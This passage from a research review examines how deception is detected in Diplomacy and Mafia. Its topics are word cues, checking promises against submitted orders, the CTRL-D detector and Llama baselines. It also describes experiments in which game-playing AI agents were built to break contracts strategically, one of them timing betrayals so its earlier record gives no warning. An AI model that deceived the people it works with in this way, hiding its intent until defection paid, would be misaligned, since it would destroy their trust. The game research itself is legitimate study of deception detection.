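The findings conflict most clearly on tone. Researchers expect liars to sound more negative, perhaps because lying makes them uncomfortable, but Diplomacy betrayers sounded more positive. They have good reason to, since they need the ally to keep cooperating until the attack. Only words about time show the same pattern in every column, but the columns measure different things, from a betrayer making fewer plans for next year to an honest player mentioning a busy weekend.

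Mafia games provide much more text. *The Mafiascum Dataset* (de Ruiter and Kachergis, 2018) tested established cues to deception on over 700 games from an internet forum. It combined everything one player wrote in one game into a single document, for more than 9,000 documents in total. A program can measure a habit such as using "I" less often far more reliably over a whole game than in a single message. But combining the messages hides changes during the game, like the reversal in politeness before a betrayal. The labels come from the players' roles, so the cues are not specific to lies. *UNIDECOR* (2023) put the Mafiascum and Diplomacy data into one corpus to let researchers compare detectors across them.

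Research outside games shows how little a single cue usually reveals. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, cite an earlier meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, that looked at individual cues counted with word lists. The average effect was g = 0.26, meaning that liars and truth-tellers differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. With equal numbers of lies and truths, this can be converted to accuracy as follows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

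accuracy = Φ(g / 2) = Φ(0.13) ≈ 55%

Models that combine many cues do better. Loconte and colleagues analysed 3,653 models and found an average accuracy of 74.4%, after adjusting for unequal numbers of lies and truths. This is well above the 57% in the betrayal study, but there are good reasons not to expect similar accuracy in Diplomacy. Much of the research concerns fake reviews. In the most widely reused datasets, the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid crowd workers, so a program can score well by learning how the two groups write. Testing a model on a different dataset lowered its predicted accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on average, and some models fell to chance when tested on another kind of deception.

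Models also performed poorly when lies and truths were very unequal in number. With 90% of statements in one class, their average predicted accuracy was 83.6%, below the 90% they would get by always choosing the larger class. In Diplomacy, more than 90% of messages are truthful.

Velutharambath and colleagues tested the usual cues more directly. They asked people to write persuasive arguments about claims such as that camels store water in their humps, and to report what they believed. They labelled an argument deceptive if the writer didn't believe it. In three collections of such arguments, two in German and one in English, the correlations between the cues and deception were negligible and not statistically significant. Models that worked well on other datasets performed close to chance on these three. Some of the other English datasets showed significant cues, but the effects were small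 and the cues varied between datasets.

Lies in Diplomacy may still be detectable despite these results. Someone asked by a researcher to argue for a false claim about camels has little to lose if readers see through it. A Diplomacy player has to keep up the lie with someone they talk to for weeks, and may lose the game if caught. Stronger motives and longer relationships could produce cues that the arguments lack. But the results make it unsafe to assume that a word list from one setting will work in another, so a list based on other kinds of lying may not work in Diplomacy.

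In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in messages between human players, including compliments, apologies and reassurance. They compared the tactics with how many supply centres each player gained that year, so they studied success rather than lying. All eight tactics were associated with larger gains, but the correlations were weak, at 0.15 for compliments, 0.18 for apologies and 0.20 for building rapport. Friendly messages are thus common among players who are doing well, whether or not they are planning a betrayal. An advisor that treated warmth as a warning sign would probably raise many false alarms about good allies.

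Talk about specific moves had the strongest link to success, with a correlation of 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that specific plans are hard to fake because working them out takes effort and sharing them carries risk. This fits the finding that future betrayers plan less, but a skilled liar can still put in the effort. For example, Italy gave Germany specific and correct convoy instructions in a message that Italy labelled as a lie.

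Players can learn to avoid any cue in the wording. If everyone knew that betrayers were too cheerful and made too few plans, a betrayer could write a gloomier message with a detailed plan for next year. Niculae and colleagues did not expect high accuracy because, if there were a reliable recipe for spotting betrayal, players would use it and betrayals would hardly ever succeed.

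## How are promises checked against moves?

Players who learn to avoid suspicious wording still can't hide the orders they finally submit. Wongkamjan and colleagues built a detector that turns messages into proposed orders and checks whether the players submitted them. They used it on 24 games between people and Cicero. Experts reviewed a sample of the messages and found that about half of the detector's flags were right.

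### From a message to an order

In an example from Wongkamjan and colleagues, England tells Germany that it can take St Petersburg from Russia if it is in Sweden next turn. England adds, "I will support you there," and Germany agrees. Anyone looking at the board can see that England must mean its fleet in Norway and a German fleet in the Skagerrak, the sea next to Sweden. To keep its promise, England has to give this order:

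F NWY S F SKA - SWE

Here F means fleet, S means support and the dash means a move. Germany's side of the agreement is F SKA - SWE.

The researchers used Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation that shows the meaning of a sentence as a graph, to get from the message to the order. Banarescu, Bonial and colleagues (2012) explain in *Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) 1.0 Specification* that AMR does not annotate individual words, and that one graph may stand for any number of sentences. "I'll back your move to Sweden" and "You'll have my support into Sweden" could therefore have the same graph. A parsing program produces the graph from the text, but the text does not contain the whole order.

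| Part of the order | In the message | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Player giving support | "I" | England, the sender |
| Supporting unit | Not stated | The fleet in Norway |
| Player receiving support | "you" | Germany, the receiver |
| Supported unit | Not stated | The fleet in the Skagerrak |
| Destination | "there" | Sweden |

"There" could also mean St Petersburg, but a fleet in the Skagerrak can't reach St Petersburg in one turn. The timing is less clear, because Wongkamjan and colleagues quote the message once with "next turn" and once with "this turn". A program that compares a promise with the wrong turn's orders could wrongly label an honest player a liar.

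Older Diplomacy programs avoided these problems by negotiating in a formal language. DAIDE's *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax* arranges this language in levels, from peace and alliances to proposed orders and more complicated deals. Each part of a message has a fixed position, so a player can't leave out which unit they mean. AMR allows missing parts, so it suits the way people write better. The researchers kept DAIDE concepts such as "move" and "ally" and added others, including "attack" and "threaten". They also mapped "stab", "traitor" and "treason" to a single concept for betrayal.

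### How much players leave out

Annotators drew graphs by hand for 8,878 utterances from the games that Peskov and colleagues collected. The utterances ranged from one word to several sentences. The annotators left the graph empty for utterances such as "Lemme think about your idea", which don't mention moves or alliances.

| Content of the graph | Utterances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 4,412 | 50% |
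| Missing details, such as a unit's type, location or country | 3,306 | 37% |
| An agreement that doesn't say what the player is agreeing to | 562 | 6% |
| Complete | 598 | 7% |

Only 13% of the 4,466 utterances with some content were complete. Players leave out details because both sides can see the map. Austria, for example, told Italy it was moving to Brest without saying from where. The annotators could look up the sender, the receiver, the season and usually the map.

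The researchers then trained a parser to produce these graphs and tested it on games not used in training. They measured its agreement with the human graphs using SMATCH, which breaks each graph into small facts, such as "the destination is Sweden", and lines up the two graphs so that as many facts as possible match. The score is the F1 of the matching facts, usually given out of 100. If a human graph contains ten facts and the parser produces eight, six of them right, its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.60, which gives a score of 67. The best version of the parser scored about the same.

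| Version of the parser | SMATCH | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on general English | 22.8 | |
| Trained further on the Diplomacy graphs | 61.9 | 39.1 |
| Sender and receiver added to the input | 64.6 | 2.7 |
| Sender and receiver encoded separately | 65.4 | 0.8 |
| Pronouns replaced with country names, and some abbreviations with full province names | 66.6 | 1.2 |

Most of the improvement came from training on Diplomacy messages. Some of it probably came from learning to ignore small talk, which general AMR covers in full but the Diplomacy annotators left out. The later changes supplied information a human reader would already have. For example, the parser can't tell from the word "I" alone that England is making the promise.

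SMATCH gives credit for a graph that is partly right, so a score of 66.6 does not mean that the parser gets two-thirds of orders right. Even one wrong province can make a kept promise look broken, so the researchers had to test the detector separately.

### Comparing the promise with the orders

Under Wongkamjan and colleagues' rule for broken commitments, Germany has kept its word if its final orders include F SKA - SWE. If Germany instead sends the fleet to attack Norway, it has broken its commitment. England's promise is checked separately, so England kept its word if it ordered the support, even if Germany never moved to Sweden.

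The researchers also used the parsed messages to measure persuasion. They asked human players to enter their planned moves before the talking began, and took Cicero's plans from the program. They counted a player as persuaded if the player's final orders included a move that another player had suggested and that was not in the original plan. For example, England persuaded Germany if Germany had planned to enter the North Sea but moved to Sweden after England suggested it.

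The rule for broken commitments ignores these early plans, though they could help separate lies from changes of mind. If Germany was already planning to attack Norway before the conversation, agreed to go to Sweden, and then attacked Norway anyway, it probably never meant to keep its word.

To test the detector, experts judged 4,792 messages from the games with Cicero.

| | Detector flagged the message | Detector did not flag it |
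|---|---|---|
| Experts judged it a lie | 20 | 8 |
| Experts did not | 19 | 4,745 |

The detector flagged 39 messages as lies, and experts agreed on 20 of them, for a precision of 0.51. It caught 20 of the 28 lies the experts found, for a recall of 0.71. Both figures are rough because there were so few lies. The detector wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the messages that experts considered honest, but lies were so rare that these errors made up almost half of its flags. For persuasion, precision was 0.81 and recall was 0.72.

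Some of the false alarms came from the parser. In one case, Turkey offered its cooperation if Italy retreated from Serbia to Budapest. Italy agreed to do so if an attack forced its unit out of Serbia. The parser turned this into a promise to move *to* Serbia, and the detector flagged Italy for not ordering that move. The parser also sometimes invented a move to go with short answers such as "Sure".

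Researchers can also have a language model compare the messages with the orders. *SPIN-Bench* (2025), a test of planning and social reasoning in language models, includes a prompt that asks whether a player accepted each proposal, and why. In the prompt's example, Germany asks Austria to support its army's move from Berlin to Silesia, and Austria agrees. Austria then orders no support, and Germany doesn't attempt the move. But none of Austria's units is next to Silesia, so Austria could not have kept its promise. A person or program making the comparison needs to check the map before treating this as deception.

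AI players may also break promises through incompetence. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), general-purpose language models played the game without special training, and the game software rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders as invalid. A model that promises support and then writes the order incorrectly has broken its promise, but it may not have been deceptive.

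### What the comparison misses

Some of the researchers work at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. In the institute's news article *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, Lee says the method let the researchers count instances of deception. This is only partly true, because broken commitments and lies don't fully overlap.

In one conversation, Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear. France agreed, marked its answer as true, and then moved into Burgundy. In another, England said it was holding London, marked this as true, and then moved its army to Edinburgh. The detector flagged both messages. If the players marked them honestly, they meant what they said and changed their minds later.

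Wongkamjan and colleagues compared players' own labels with the experts' judgements for 1,611 messages from four games. Players marked 75 messages as lies and experts marked 16, but only three messages were marked by both. If the experts' judgements had been the only labels, 72 of the 75 lies that players admitted to would have counted as honest messages. Some of the disagreement comes from players who were honest when they wrote and later broke their promises. Players could also mark a message as a lie for reasons unrelated to moves, such as a false claim about another player or vagueness about an alliance.

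Lies about alliances are particularly hard to catch by checking promises against moves. In one game, Turkey proposed working together and Italy accepted, as long as Turkey didn't build too many fleets. Italy was deceiving Turkey, but it hadn't promised a specific move, so the detector had nothing to compare with Italy's orders.

Most lies probably can't be checked against a particular order. *Should I Trust You?* sorted the 842 lies in Peskov and colleagues' data by keyword, and only 286, about a third, contained words such as "support", "move" or "convoy". The count is rough, since "hold on a minute" would be counted as a message about moves.

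Better parsing would help only a little with these lies. CTRL-D, the detector in *Should I Trust You?*, also uses AMR to find proposals in messages. It missed 61 of the 80 lies in its test, and 41 of those contained no proposal that could be turned into orders. When the researchers corrected the AMR graphs for the other 20 by hand, CTRL-D caught about five more lies, raising its recall from 0.238 to 0.300.

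Wongkamjan and colleagues' detector also misses promises that players work out over several messages, because it looks back only one message. In one long conversation about attacking England together, France and Germany agreed to keep armies away from their shared border. Germany planned to enter the Ruhr, on that border, but the detector did not connect the move with the earlier agreement.

Even when the comparison works, it comes too late to protect the player from a broken promise, because the orders are already final. It can only help the player decide whom to trust next turn. To warn a player in time, a detector has to predict what the other side will do.

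### Agreements without conversation

Kramár and colleagues avoided having to interpret English by having programs negotiate through formal contracts. A contract gives each of two players a set of permitted actions for the next turn, and any action outside that set is a breach. For example, a contract might require a unit in Piedmont to move to Marseilles and forbid a unit in the Ruhr to enter Burgundy. Contracts can therefore include promises *not* to do something. Wongkamjan and colleagues' formula, as written, doesn't fit these promises because it counts a promise as broken when an order is missing, whereas a player who has promised to stay out of Burgundy breaks that promise by giving an order.

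Kramár and colleagues started with programs that could play Diplomacy but not communicate. These programs had learned from human games and then improved by playing. The researchers added two ways to make agreements:

- In the first, the only possible contract was peace. Neither side could move into a province that the other occupied, enter or hold a supply centre that the other owned, or help anyone else to do so. The contract took effect if both sides proposed it.
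- In the second, a program could offer each of the others a contract that specified every move for both sides. Each program then chose one contract from those it had offered or received, and a deal required both sides to choose the same one.

The programs judged a contract by simulating the next turn with and without it. When choosing between detailed contracts, they looked for a high value of:

(d₁ − n₁) × (d₂ − n₂)

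Here d₁ and d₂ are the two players' estimated chances of winning with the deal, and n₁ and n₂ are their chances without it. The deal with the largest product of the two players' gains is the *Nash bargaining solution*, a standard way of choosing a deal that benefits both sides. Suppose one deal would raise England's chance of winning by five percentage points and Germany's by one, while another would raise both by three. The products are 5 and 9, so the programs would choose the second deal.

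At first the programs had to keep their contracts. The researchers then introduced *deviators*, which made agreements in the same way but could break them. A *conditional deviator* assumed that its partner would keep the contract, and broke it whenever doing so seemed advantageous.

The researchers tried two defences. Some programs refused further deals with any player that had broken a contract with them. Others punished the offender for the rest of the game by choosing moves that maximised their own chance of winning minus the offender's. The punishers never broke contracts themselves.

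| Programs compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Negotiators with binding contracts against programs that could not communicate | Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often with detailed contracts, and up to 1.56 times as often with peace contracts |
| Conditional deviators against negotiators that took no action over breaches | Deviators won two to three times as often |
| Conditional deviators against programs that stopped dealing with them | Deviators had a much smaller advantage, or none |
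| Conditional deviators against a majority of punishers | Deviators won less often than punishers |

Punishment worked in these experiments partly because the programs always knew when someone had broken a contract. Players who relied on Wongkamjan and colleagues' detector would not know this for certain, and if they punished everyone it flagged, nearly half the time they would punish someone the experts considered honest. Punishment also has a drawback, since a program trying to hurt an offender is no longer playing only to win. Kramár and colleagues found that their population of punishers was not completely stable, because programs could gain by giving up punishment or by starting to break contracts themselves.

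The researchers also designed a deviator that kept every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. They tested different thresholds for these two conditions, running more than 40,000 games for each combination, each with one deviator against six punishers.

With peace contracts, the best version won only 1.7% more often than the punishers, and with detailed contracts it won 1.0% more often. It kept at least 99.7% of its contracts. In the games where it broke a peace contract, it did not do so until turn 82 on average. Those games lasted 101 turns on average, and it won 53% of them.

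Until its first breach, this deviator behaved exactly like a program that always kept its word, so checking its past promises against its moves would have given the other players no warning. A player facing such an opponent would have to consider how much the opponent could gain by breaking its word now, and whether anyone could still punish it.

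## Can the board show that an offer is too good to be true?

The board can only partly show that an offer is too good to be true. Before anyone submits orders, a program can estimate how much a player would gain by breaking a promise and how much the other side would lose, but it can't determine whether the player intends to break it. CTRL-D, the detector from *Should I Trust You?*, uses both estimates. In a test on 1,000 messages between human players, it flagged 20, and 19 of them were lies, but it missed about three-quarters of all the lies.

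The name is short for "CounTerfactual RL against Deception". RL stands for reinforcement learning, the training through repeated play that gave Cicero its value function. "Counterfactual" refers to comparing what would happen if both players kept their agreement, if only one did, and so on.

### Bait, Switch and Edge

CTRL-D works on proposals, which it extracts from messages using AMR. A full proposal contains the orders the sender wants the receiver to give and the orders the sender promises in return. In one of Peskov and colleagues' games, for example, Russia told Turkey that it would move its army from Ukraine to Galicia and asked Turkey to support the move. Turkey agreed, but Russia had marked its message as a lie.

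Call the sender player j and the receiver player i. Four sets of orders matter:

- â_i is what j asks i to do.
- â_j is what j promises to do.
- a_i is what i would otherwise do.
- a_j is what j would do instead of keeping the promise.

The value function's estimate for player i is u_i(x, y) when i gives the orders x and j gives the orders y. CTRL-D calculates three differences from these estimates.

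| Measure | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(a_i, â_j) | How much i gains by accepting, if j keeps the promise |
| Switch | u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j) | How much i loses if i accepts and j breaks the promise |
| Edge | u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j) | How much j gains from i's acceptance, if j breaks the promise |

The names come from the language of scams, in which a swindler attracts the victim with bait, switches it for something worse and profits. An offer that is too good to be true should score high on all three measures.

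The message supplies â_i and â_j, but CTRL-D has to estimate a_i and a_j. For a_i, the researchers draw a set of orders from Cicero's policy. This gives a sensible plan for player i, but a human in that seat may have a different one. For a_j, they use an alternative that would let the sender attack or take advantage of the receiver.

The value of a set of orders also depends on what the other five players do, but the formulas leave them out. In the example the researchers use to introduce the problem, Italy tells France that it is moving its army from Tyrolia to Munich, and France thanks Italy and relies on this. Italy doesn't attack, and Germany takes Burgundy and later Marseilles from France. To see the danger in Italy's message, a program would have to predict the German attack as well.

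Italy also didn't ask France for anything in that message. If a request asks for nothing beyond what the receiver would have done anyway, â_i and a_i are the same, so Bait and Edge are both zero. The formulas therefore work less well for lies that make a player feel safe enough to leave a province undefended than for lies that come with a request.

### A worked example

In an invented example, Italy has armies in Tyrolia and Piedmont, and France has an army in Burgundy. Italy promises to attack the Germans in Munich from Tyrolia and asks France to support the attack from Burgundy. France had been planning to move that army back to Marseilles, which is empty and borders Piedmont. If Italy breaks its promise, it will send its army in Piedmont into Marseilles.

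| France's army in Burgundy | Italy attacks | Value for France | Value for Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports Italy | Munich | 0.22 | Not used |
| Returns to Marseilles | Munich | 0.17 | Not used |
| Supports Italy | Marseilles | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Returns to Marseilles | Marseilles | Not used | 0.18 |

France is the receiver, i, and Italy is the sender, j. The three measures are:

Bait = 0.22 − 0.17 = 0.05

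Switch = 0.22 − 0.10 = 0.12

Edge = 0.24 − 0.18 = 0.06

If Italy is honest, France does better by helping than by going home, so the offer is attractive. If Italy is lying, France loses more than twice as much as it hoped to gain, because it has supported an attack that never came and left Marseilles open. Italy profits from France's trust because, if the French army had gone back to Marseilles, it would have met the Italian army with equal strength and neither would have got in.

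The three measures use only five of the eight values in the table. One of the unused values is how well Italy does if it keeps its word, and without that value France can't tell whether Italy would gain by lying. Suppose betrayal is worth 0.24 to Italy. Italy gains by betraying France if honest cooperation is worth 0.20 and loses if it is worth 0.27, but Edge is 0.06 in both cases. Edge measures how useful France's trust is to Italy once Italy has decided to break its promise. CTRL-D can make up for this only if it picks an a_j that Italy might prefer to keeping its word.

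*Should I Trust You?* analyzes a real position in which Austria and Italy are allies and Italy has been fighting Turkey. Austria tells Italy that Turkey is about to attack its army in Serbia, and asks the Italian army in Trieste to support Serbia in holding. Austria is lying and wants to take Trieste. The researchers report values of about 0.054 for Bait, 0.102 for Switch and 0.011 for Edge.

They suggest that a human Italy might help without thinking much about it, since Austria is an ally. Cicero's alternative plan for Italy was to attack Vienna, which shows that it gave the alliance little weight. The Edge is small in this example because, once Austria has decided to attack Trieste, Italy's help in Serbia adds little to what Austria would get anyway. Switch is about nine times as large, so the main warning is how much Italy could lose, which a player would want to know even if the ally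 were honest.

### Opportunity and intention

Suppose Italy makes the offer from the invented example in two games, with the same words and the same armies in the same places. In one game it plans to attack Munich, and in the other it plans to take Marseilles. CTRL-D receives the same text and the same three values both times, so it has to give the same answer, and that answer will be wrong in one of the games.

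Honest offers often have high values too. A good plan for two players gives both of them a reason to join, so Bait is positive. Switch is often positive as well, because each player would suffer if the other didn't do their part. The three measures can help detect lies only if players lie more often when they have more to gain. This is a reasonable assumption about Diplomacy, but it holds only on average, so it is little help in judging a particular player.

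In the test on 1,000 messages, CTRL-D's one false alarm was an honest offer from Germany to Russia. Germany said that Austria had asked it to help put pressure on Warsaw, but that it did not intend to help. It recommended that Russia use its army in Silesia to support another Russian unit's move from Rumania to Galicia. Germany promised not to interfere if Russia kept its Baltic fleet busy defending Sweden against England. According to the researchers, Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its word.

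Such an offer is hard to judge from the map. Silesia borders Berlin and Munich, and the Baltic Sea borders Berlin and Kiel, so the Russian units that Germany wanted to keep busy were those closest to German supply centres. Germany would have wanted this whether it was planning to attack Russia or only wanted to be left in peace.

A betrayal may also hurt the betrayer more than the value function shows. The function's inputs are the board and the orders, so it can't directly measure the loss of trust. Russia might take revenge for years or forward Germany's messages to everyone else. Kramár and colleagues' programs gained much less from breaking contracts when the other players punished them. A German player who expects punishment may therefore keep a promise that looks unprofitable on the board.

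Another way to use the board is to estimate how likely the other player is to keep the agreement. Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, predict which agreements between Diplomacy players will hold. They find possible agreements by comparing the moves that Cicero's models expect from a unit before and after the players talk. They then give each agreement α a score for each player:

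score_i(α) = V_i(α) × B_i(α)

Here V_i is the value of the agreement to player i, and B_i is player i's belief about how likely the other player is to honour it. Suppose an agreement is worth 0.22 to France. If France thinks Italy is 80% likely to keep its word, France's score is 0.176. If France thinks it only 30% likely, the score is 0.066. The agreement's overall score is the product of the two players' scores.

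Kulkarni and colleagues report that their score was high for agreements players were likely to honour and low for those they were likely to violate. Unlike Bait, Switch and Edge, the score includes an estimate of what the other player will do. But that estimate also comes from Cicero's models rather than from anything the player has revealed about their intentions. A low score can also mean that the agreement is worth little to one of the players, even if both made it in good faith.

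### From three numbers to a verdict

The researchers trained a classifier to combine Bait, Switch and Edge with the text of the message, rather than choosing a level of any of them above which an offer counts as a lie. The classifier first passes the message through BERT, which summarises its wording as a list of numbers. An earlier draft of *Should I Trust You?* identifies the version used as BERT-base-uncased, which produces 768 numbers. The classifier then appends the three values to this list and passes all 771 numbers through a small three-layer neural network. The output, p, is the estimated probability that the message is a lie.

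During training, the researchers compared p with the sender's own label, y, which is 1 for a lie and 0 for the truth. The penalty for each message was the *binary cross-entropy*:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

When a message is a lie, the penalty is about 0.11 if the network gave a 0.9 probability that it was a lie, and about 2.3 if the network gave 0.1. Training adjusts the network to reduce these penalties, and the researchers went through the training data ten times.

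The training data came from Peskov and colleagues' games. Experts had written out the negotiations in 344 messages as logical forms, and a program had parsed another 1,500 messages. The 344 messages contained 59 lies but only 28 proposals, so the network had few clean examples to learn from about how the three values differ between honest and dishonest offers.

### The comparison with Llama

The researchers compared CTRL-D with Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model Meta released in 2024. They told the model it was an expert assistant helping a novice at Diplomacy, and gave it the board positions, the messages between the two players and the orders Cicero predicted for the sender. They used its answers in two ways.

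In *direct judgment*, Llama classified the sender as truthful or deceptive and briefly explained why. In *alignment judgment*, it classified each of the sender's predicted orders as consistent or inconsistent with the conversation. The message counted as deceptive if at least half of the orders were inconsistent. For example, if Italy had four units and two of their predicted orders conflicted with what it had told Austria, its message counted as deceptive.

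In the researchers' sample prompt, Austria has told Italy that France and Turkey want Austria to attack Italy, but that it won't. Italy has asked for Austria's support into Greece and offered its own support into Bulgaria. But Cicero predicts that Italy will move its army from Venice to Trieste, where Austria has a fleet.

Both methods treat Cicero's prediction as evidence of what the sender will do. The earlier draft of *Should I Trust You?* explains that the predictions came from a policy that did not use the conversation. An honest player who had just agreed to something unusual could therefore look deceptive, because Cicero would still predict the usual move.

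CTRL-D also had an advantage in the comparison because it had learned from labelled messages from the same set of games. The introduction to *Should I Trust You?* calls the Llama model "fine-tuned", but the paper's web page describes the method as zero-shot prompting, in which the model gets instructions but no labelled examples. The prompts and the description of the baselines are more consistent with zero-shot prompting.

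### Results on lies that players admitted

The first test used 1,000 messages from Peskov and colleagues' games. The senders had marked 80 of the messages as lies, a higher share than in the data as a whole. The numbers of flagged messages for the last three versions of Llama are estimates from the published precision and recall.

| Detector | Messages flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
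| CTRL-D | 20 | 0.950 | 0.238 | 0.380 |
| Llama, direct judgment | 455 | 0.095 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Llama, alignment judgment | about 34 | 0.147 | 0.065 | 0.090 |
| Llama, alignment judgment with step-by-step reasoning | about 245 | 0.094 | 0.288 | 0.141 |
| Llama, with Bait, Switch and Edge | about 570 | 0.081 | 0.575 | 0.142 |

Direct judgment caught more than twice as many lies as CTRL-D, but only by flagging almost half of all messages, including 412 true ones. Its precision was only slightly better than the 0.08 or so that random flagging would give, since 8% of the messages were lies. Its balanced accuracy was about 0.55, compared with about 0.62 for CTRL-D.

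Some of Llama's errors came from mistakes about how the game works. In one case, France told another player that it was supporting a move from the Tyrrhenian Sea to the Western Mediterranean, and asked for support for its unit in Spain. Cicero predicted that a French army in Munich would hold. Llama treated that hold as an attack on Germany and labeled the message deceptive. The researchers also think that Llama relied too heavily on Cicero's predictions, even though players usually have many reasonable orders to choose from.

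*Should I Trust You?* also lists Peskov and colleagues' scores for their best LSTM and for human players. The LSTM had a precision of 0.263 and a recall of 0.171, close to the players' scores. CTRL-D's precision is far higher than either. But the human scores match the results from Peskov and colleagues' two test games, so the players and CTRL-D did not judge the same set of messages.

In the earlier draft of *Should I Trust You?*, the goal was to "maximize recall", and the published version still has the heading "Recall-Oriented Lie Detection for Friction". But CTRL-D turned out to have high precision and low recall.

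### Which lies CTRL-D missed

Correcting the parser's errors by hand raised recall only to 0.300. The table shows what happened to all 80 lies.

| What happened to the lie | Lies |
|---|---|
| CTRL-D caught it | 19 |
| CTRL-D caught it after hand correction | 5 |
| CTRL-D missed it even after hand correction | 15 |
| It contained no parsed proposal | 41 |

In 15 cases CTRL-D had the right orders but didn't flag the message. Cicero may have estimated little gain for the sender, or the values may have looked the same as those of an honest offer.

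For the 41 lies without a proposal, CTRL-D had no offer to evaluate and could judge only the wording. Other lies in Peskov and colleagues' data show how varied such messages can be. One player apologised for forgetting to change orders entered earlier. Another wrote, "I can settle for survival. Deal." A third claimed to be covering Marseilles, Paris and Belgium, leaving the other player no chance of taking a supply centre that turn.

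The claim about Marseilles, Paris and Belgium concerns moves that anyone could check once the orders were revealed. But it is a bluff meant to discourage an attack, and the player neither requests nor offers anything. The researchers' keyword search classed it as withholding information, probably because the message began with "Not sure what your plan is". Their count of 286 lies about moves therefore leaves out some lies that a program could compare with the sender's orders.

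For messages that explicitly propose moves, the kind CTRL-D was built for, the researchers report that recall rose to 0.413 and precision fell to 0.868. They couldn't have got these figures just by dropping the other messages from the first test. CTRL-D raised only one false alarm in that test, and no whole number of correct flags gives a precision of 0.868 with at most one false alarm. The researchers must have used different messages or a different version of the classifier. The result supports the idea that CTRL-D does better with explicit offers, but it isn't directly comparable with the others.

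### How much does the board contribute?

CTRL-D's score doesn't by itself show that the three values are useful, because the classifier also uses the message text. The clearest test would be to train the same classifier on the text alone and see how much worse it does. *Should I Trust You?* does not include this comparison, but several of its other results are relevant.

The researchers first tried the three values without the text. One rule flagged a message when Bait, Switch and Edge each exceeded a threshold, and had a precision of 0.140 and a recall of 0.429. Another applied a threshold to a weighted sum of the values, and had a precision of 0.250 and a recall of 0.214. These were preliminary experiments, probably on a different set of messages, since neither recall corresponds to a whole number of lies out of 80. The results suggest that the values are weak evidence on their own. Giving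 the values to Llama did not help either. The model flagged more than half of all messages, with about the same precision as random guessing.

When the researchers replaced the classifier's text model, BERT, with RoBERTa, a similar model with better training, recall rose from 0.238 to 0.413 and precision fell from 0.950 to 0.767. The classifier caught 33 lies instead of 19 and raised ten false alarms instead of one. The three values were calculated the same way in both versions, so the change of text model accounts for the 14 extra lies caught. The researchers were unsure why precision fell. Of the 23 additional flags, 14 were correct, which many players might consider a good trade.

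The best evidence that the board helps comes from the hand-corrected proposals, with which CTRL-D caught five more lies without raising any more false alarms. Correcting a proposal changes Bait, Switch and Edge but not the text, so the extra detections must be due to those values. The board therefore does seem to help, although five lies is a small number, and the rest of CTRL-D's success could come mostly from the wording.

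### Results on Meta's games

For the second test, the researchers used games from the website webDiplomacy, to which Meta gave them access. The full collection has 40,000 games and 13 million messages, written by people and Cicero. Nobody had labelled the lies, so the researchers ran the detectors first and then had people review the flagged messages. The reviewers could see the earlier messages and the players' final orders, and judged whether the sender had done what the message promised.

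| Detector | Flagged per 1,000 messages | Precision | Confirmed per 1,000 | Not confirmed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 14 | 0.727 | about 10 | about 4 |
| Llama, alignment judgment | 66 | 0.282 | about 19 | about 47 |
| Llama, direct judgment | 413 | Not checked | | |

Direct judgment flagged too many messages for people to check. CTRL-D was again the most precise detector, but alignment judgment found almost twice as many confirmed cases. Alignment judgment also raised about 47 false alarms per 1,000 messages, compared with four for CTRL-D. It had caught only about five of 80 admitted lies, so its usefulness seems to depend heavily on the games or on how people decide what counts as deception.

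The two tests also used different labels. The first used the players' own labels, while the second compared promises with orders. If a player made an honest promise and later broke it, flagging that promise would be correct in the second test but a false alarm in the first. If CTRL-D flagged a lie about something other than the sender's orders, the reviewers had no way to confirm it.

CTRL-D's precision fell from 0.950 in the first test to 0.727 in this one. A lower base rate of lies would explain only a little of the drop. If 5% of messages were lies and CTRL-D made errors at the same rates as in the first test, its precision would be about 0.92. The different way of checking, the different players and chance could all have contributed.

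Nobody reviewed the messages that the detectors didn't flag, so recall can't be calculated for the second test. If 5% of the messages were lies, as in Peskov and colleagues' games, there would be 50 lies in every 1,000 messages, and CTRL-D's ten confirmed flags would be a fifth of them. That is close to its recall in the first test, but this rough estimate mixes lies with broken promises.

In the researchers' published examples, the two methods sometimes differ in what they catch. In one, Austria offered to support another player into Kiel in exchange for support into Bulgaria, but didn't follow through. Both CTRL-D and Llama flagged this message. In another, Russia told Austria that it planned to convoy an army from Norway to St Petersburg, and offered to withdraw its units to Ukraine and Sevastopol if Austria left Serbia and then moved a fleet to Smyrna. Llama missed the lie, while CTRL-D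 detected that the exchange was unfair.

In the third example, Germany told a neighbour that its army in Kiel would move to Munich and its army in Munich to Bohemia. It added that the neighbour was trustworthy and that they could share the victory. CTRL-D missed this lie because the parser got the orders wrong. Llama, which read the message directly, caught it.

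## Can language models spot lies told by people?

A language model can read a conversation without a parser, as Llama did in the comparison with CTRL-D. In tests on games between people, some language models have been clearly better than chance at identifying the players on the deceiving side, but little better than chance at identifying deceptive messages.

Naming a player is easier because the evidence adds up. In an invented example, two of six players are evil, evil players accuse someone in 60% of their messages, and good players do so in 40%. One accusation multiplies the odds that its author is evil by 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4), which raises the probability from 33% to 43%. A player who makes accusations in 12 out of 20 messages is another matter:

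1.5¹² × (0.4 / 0.6)⁸ = 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1

These odds raise the probability to about 72% if each message counts as separate evidence. But the calculation doesn't show which of the 20 messages, if any, was a lie.

### Finding the Mafia

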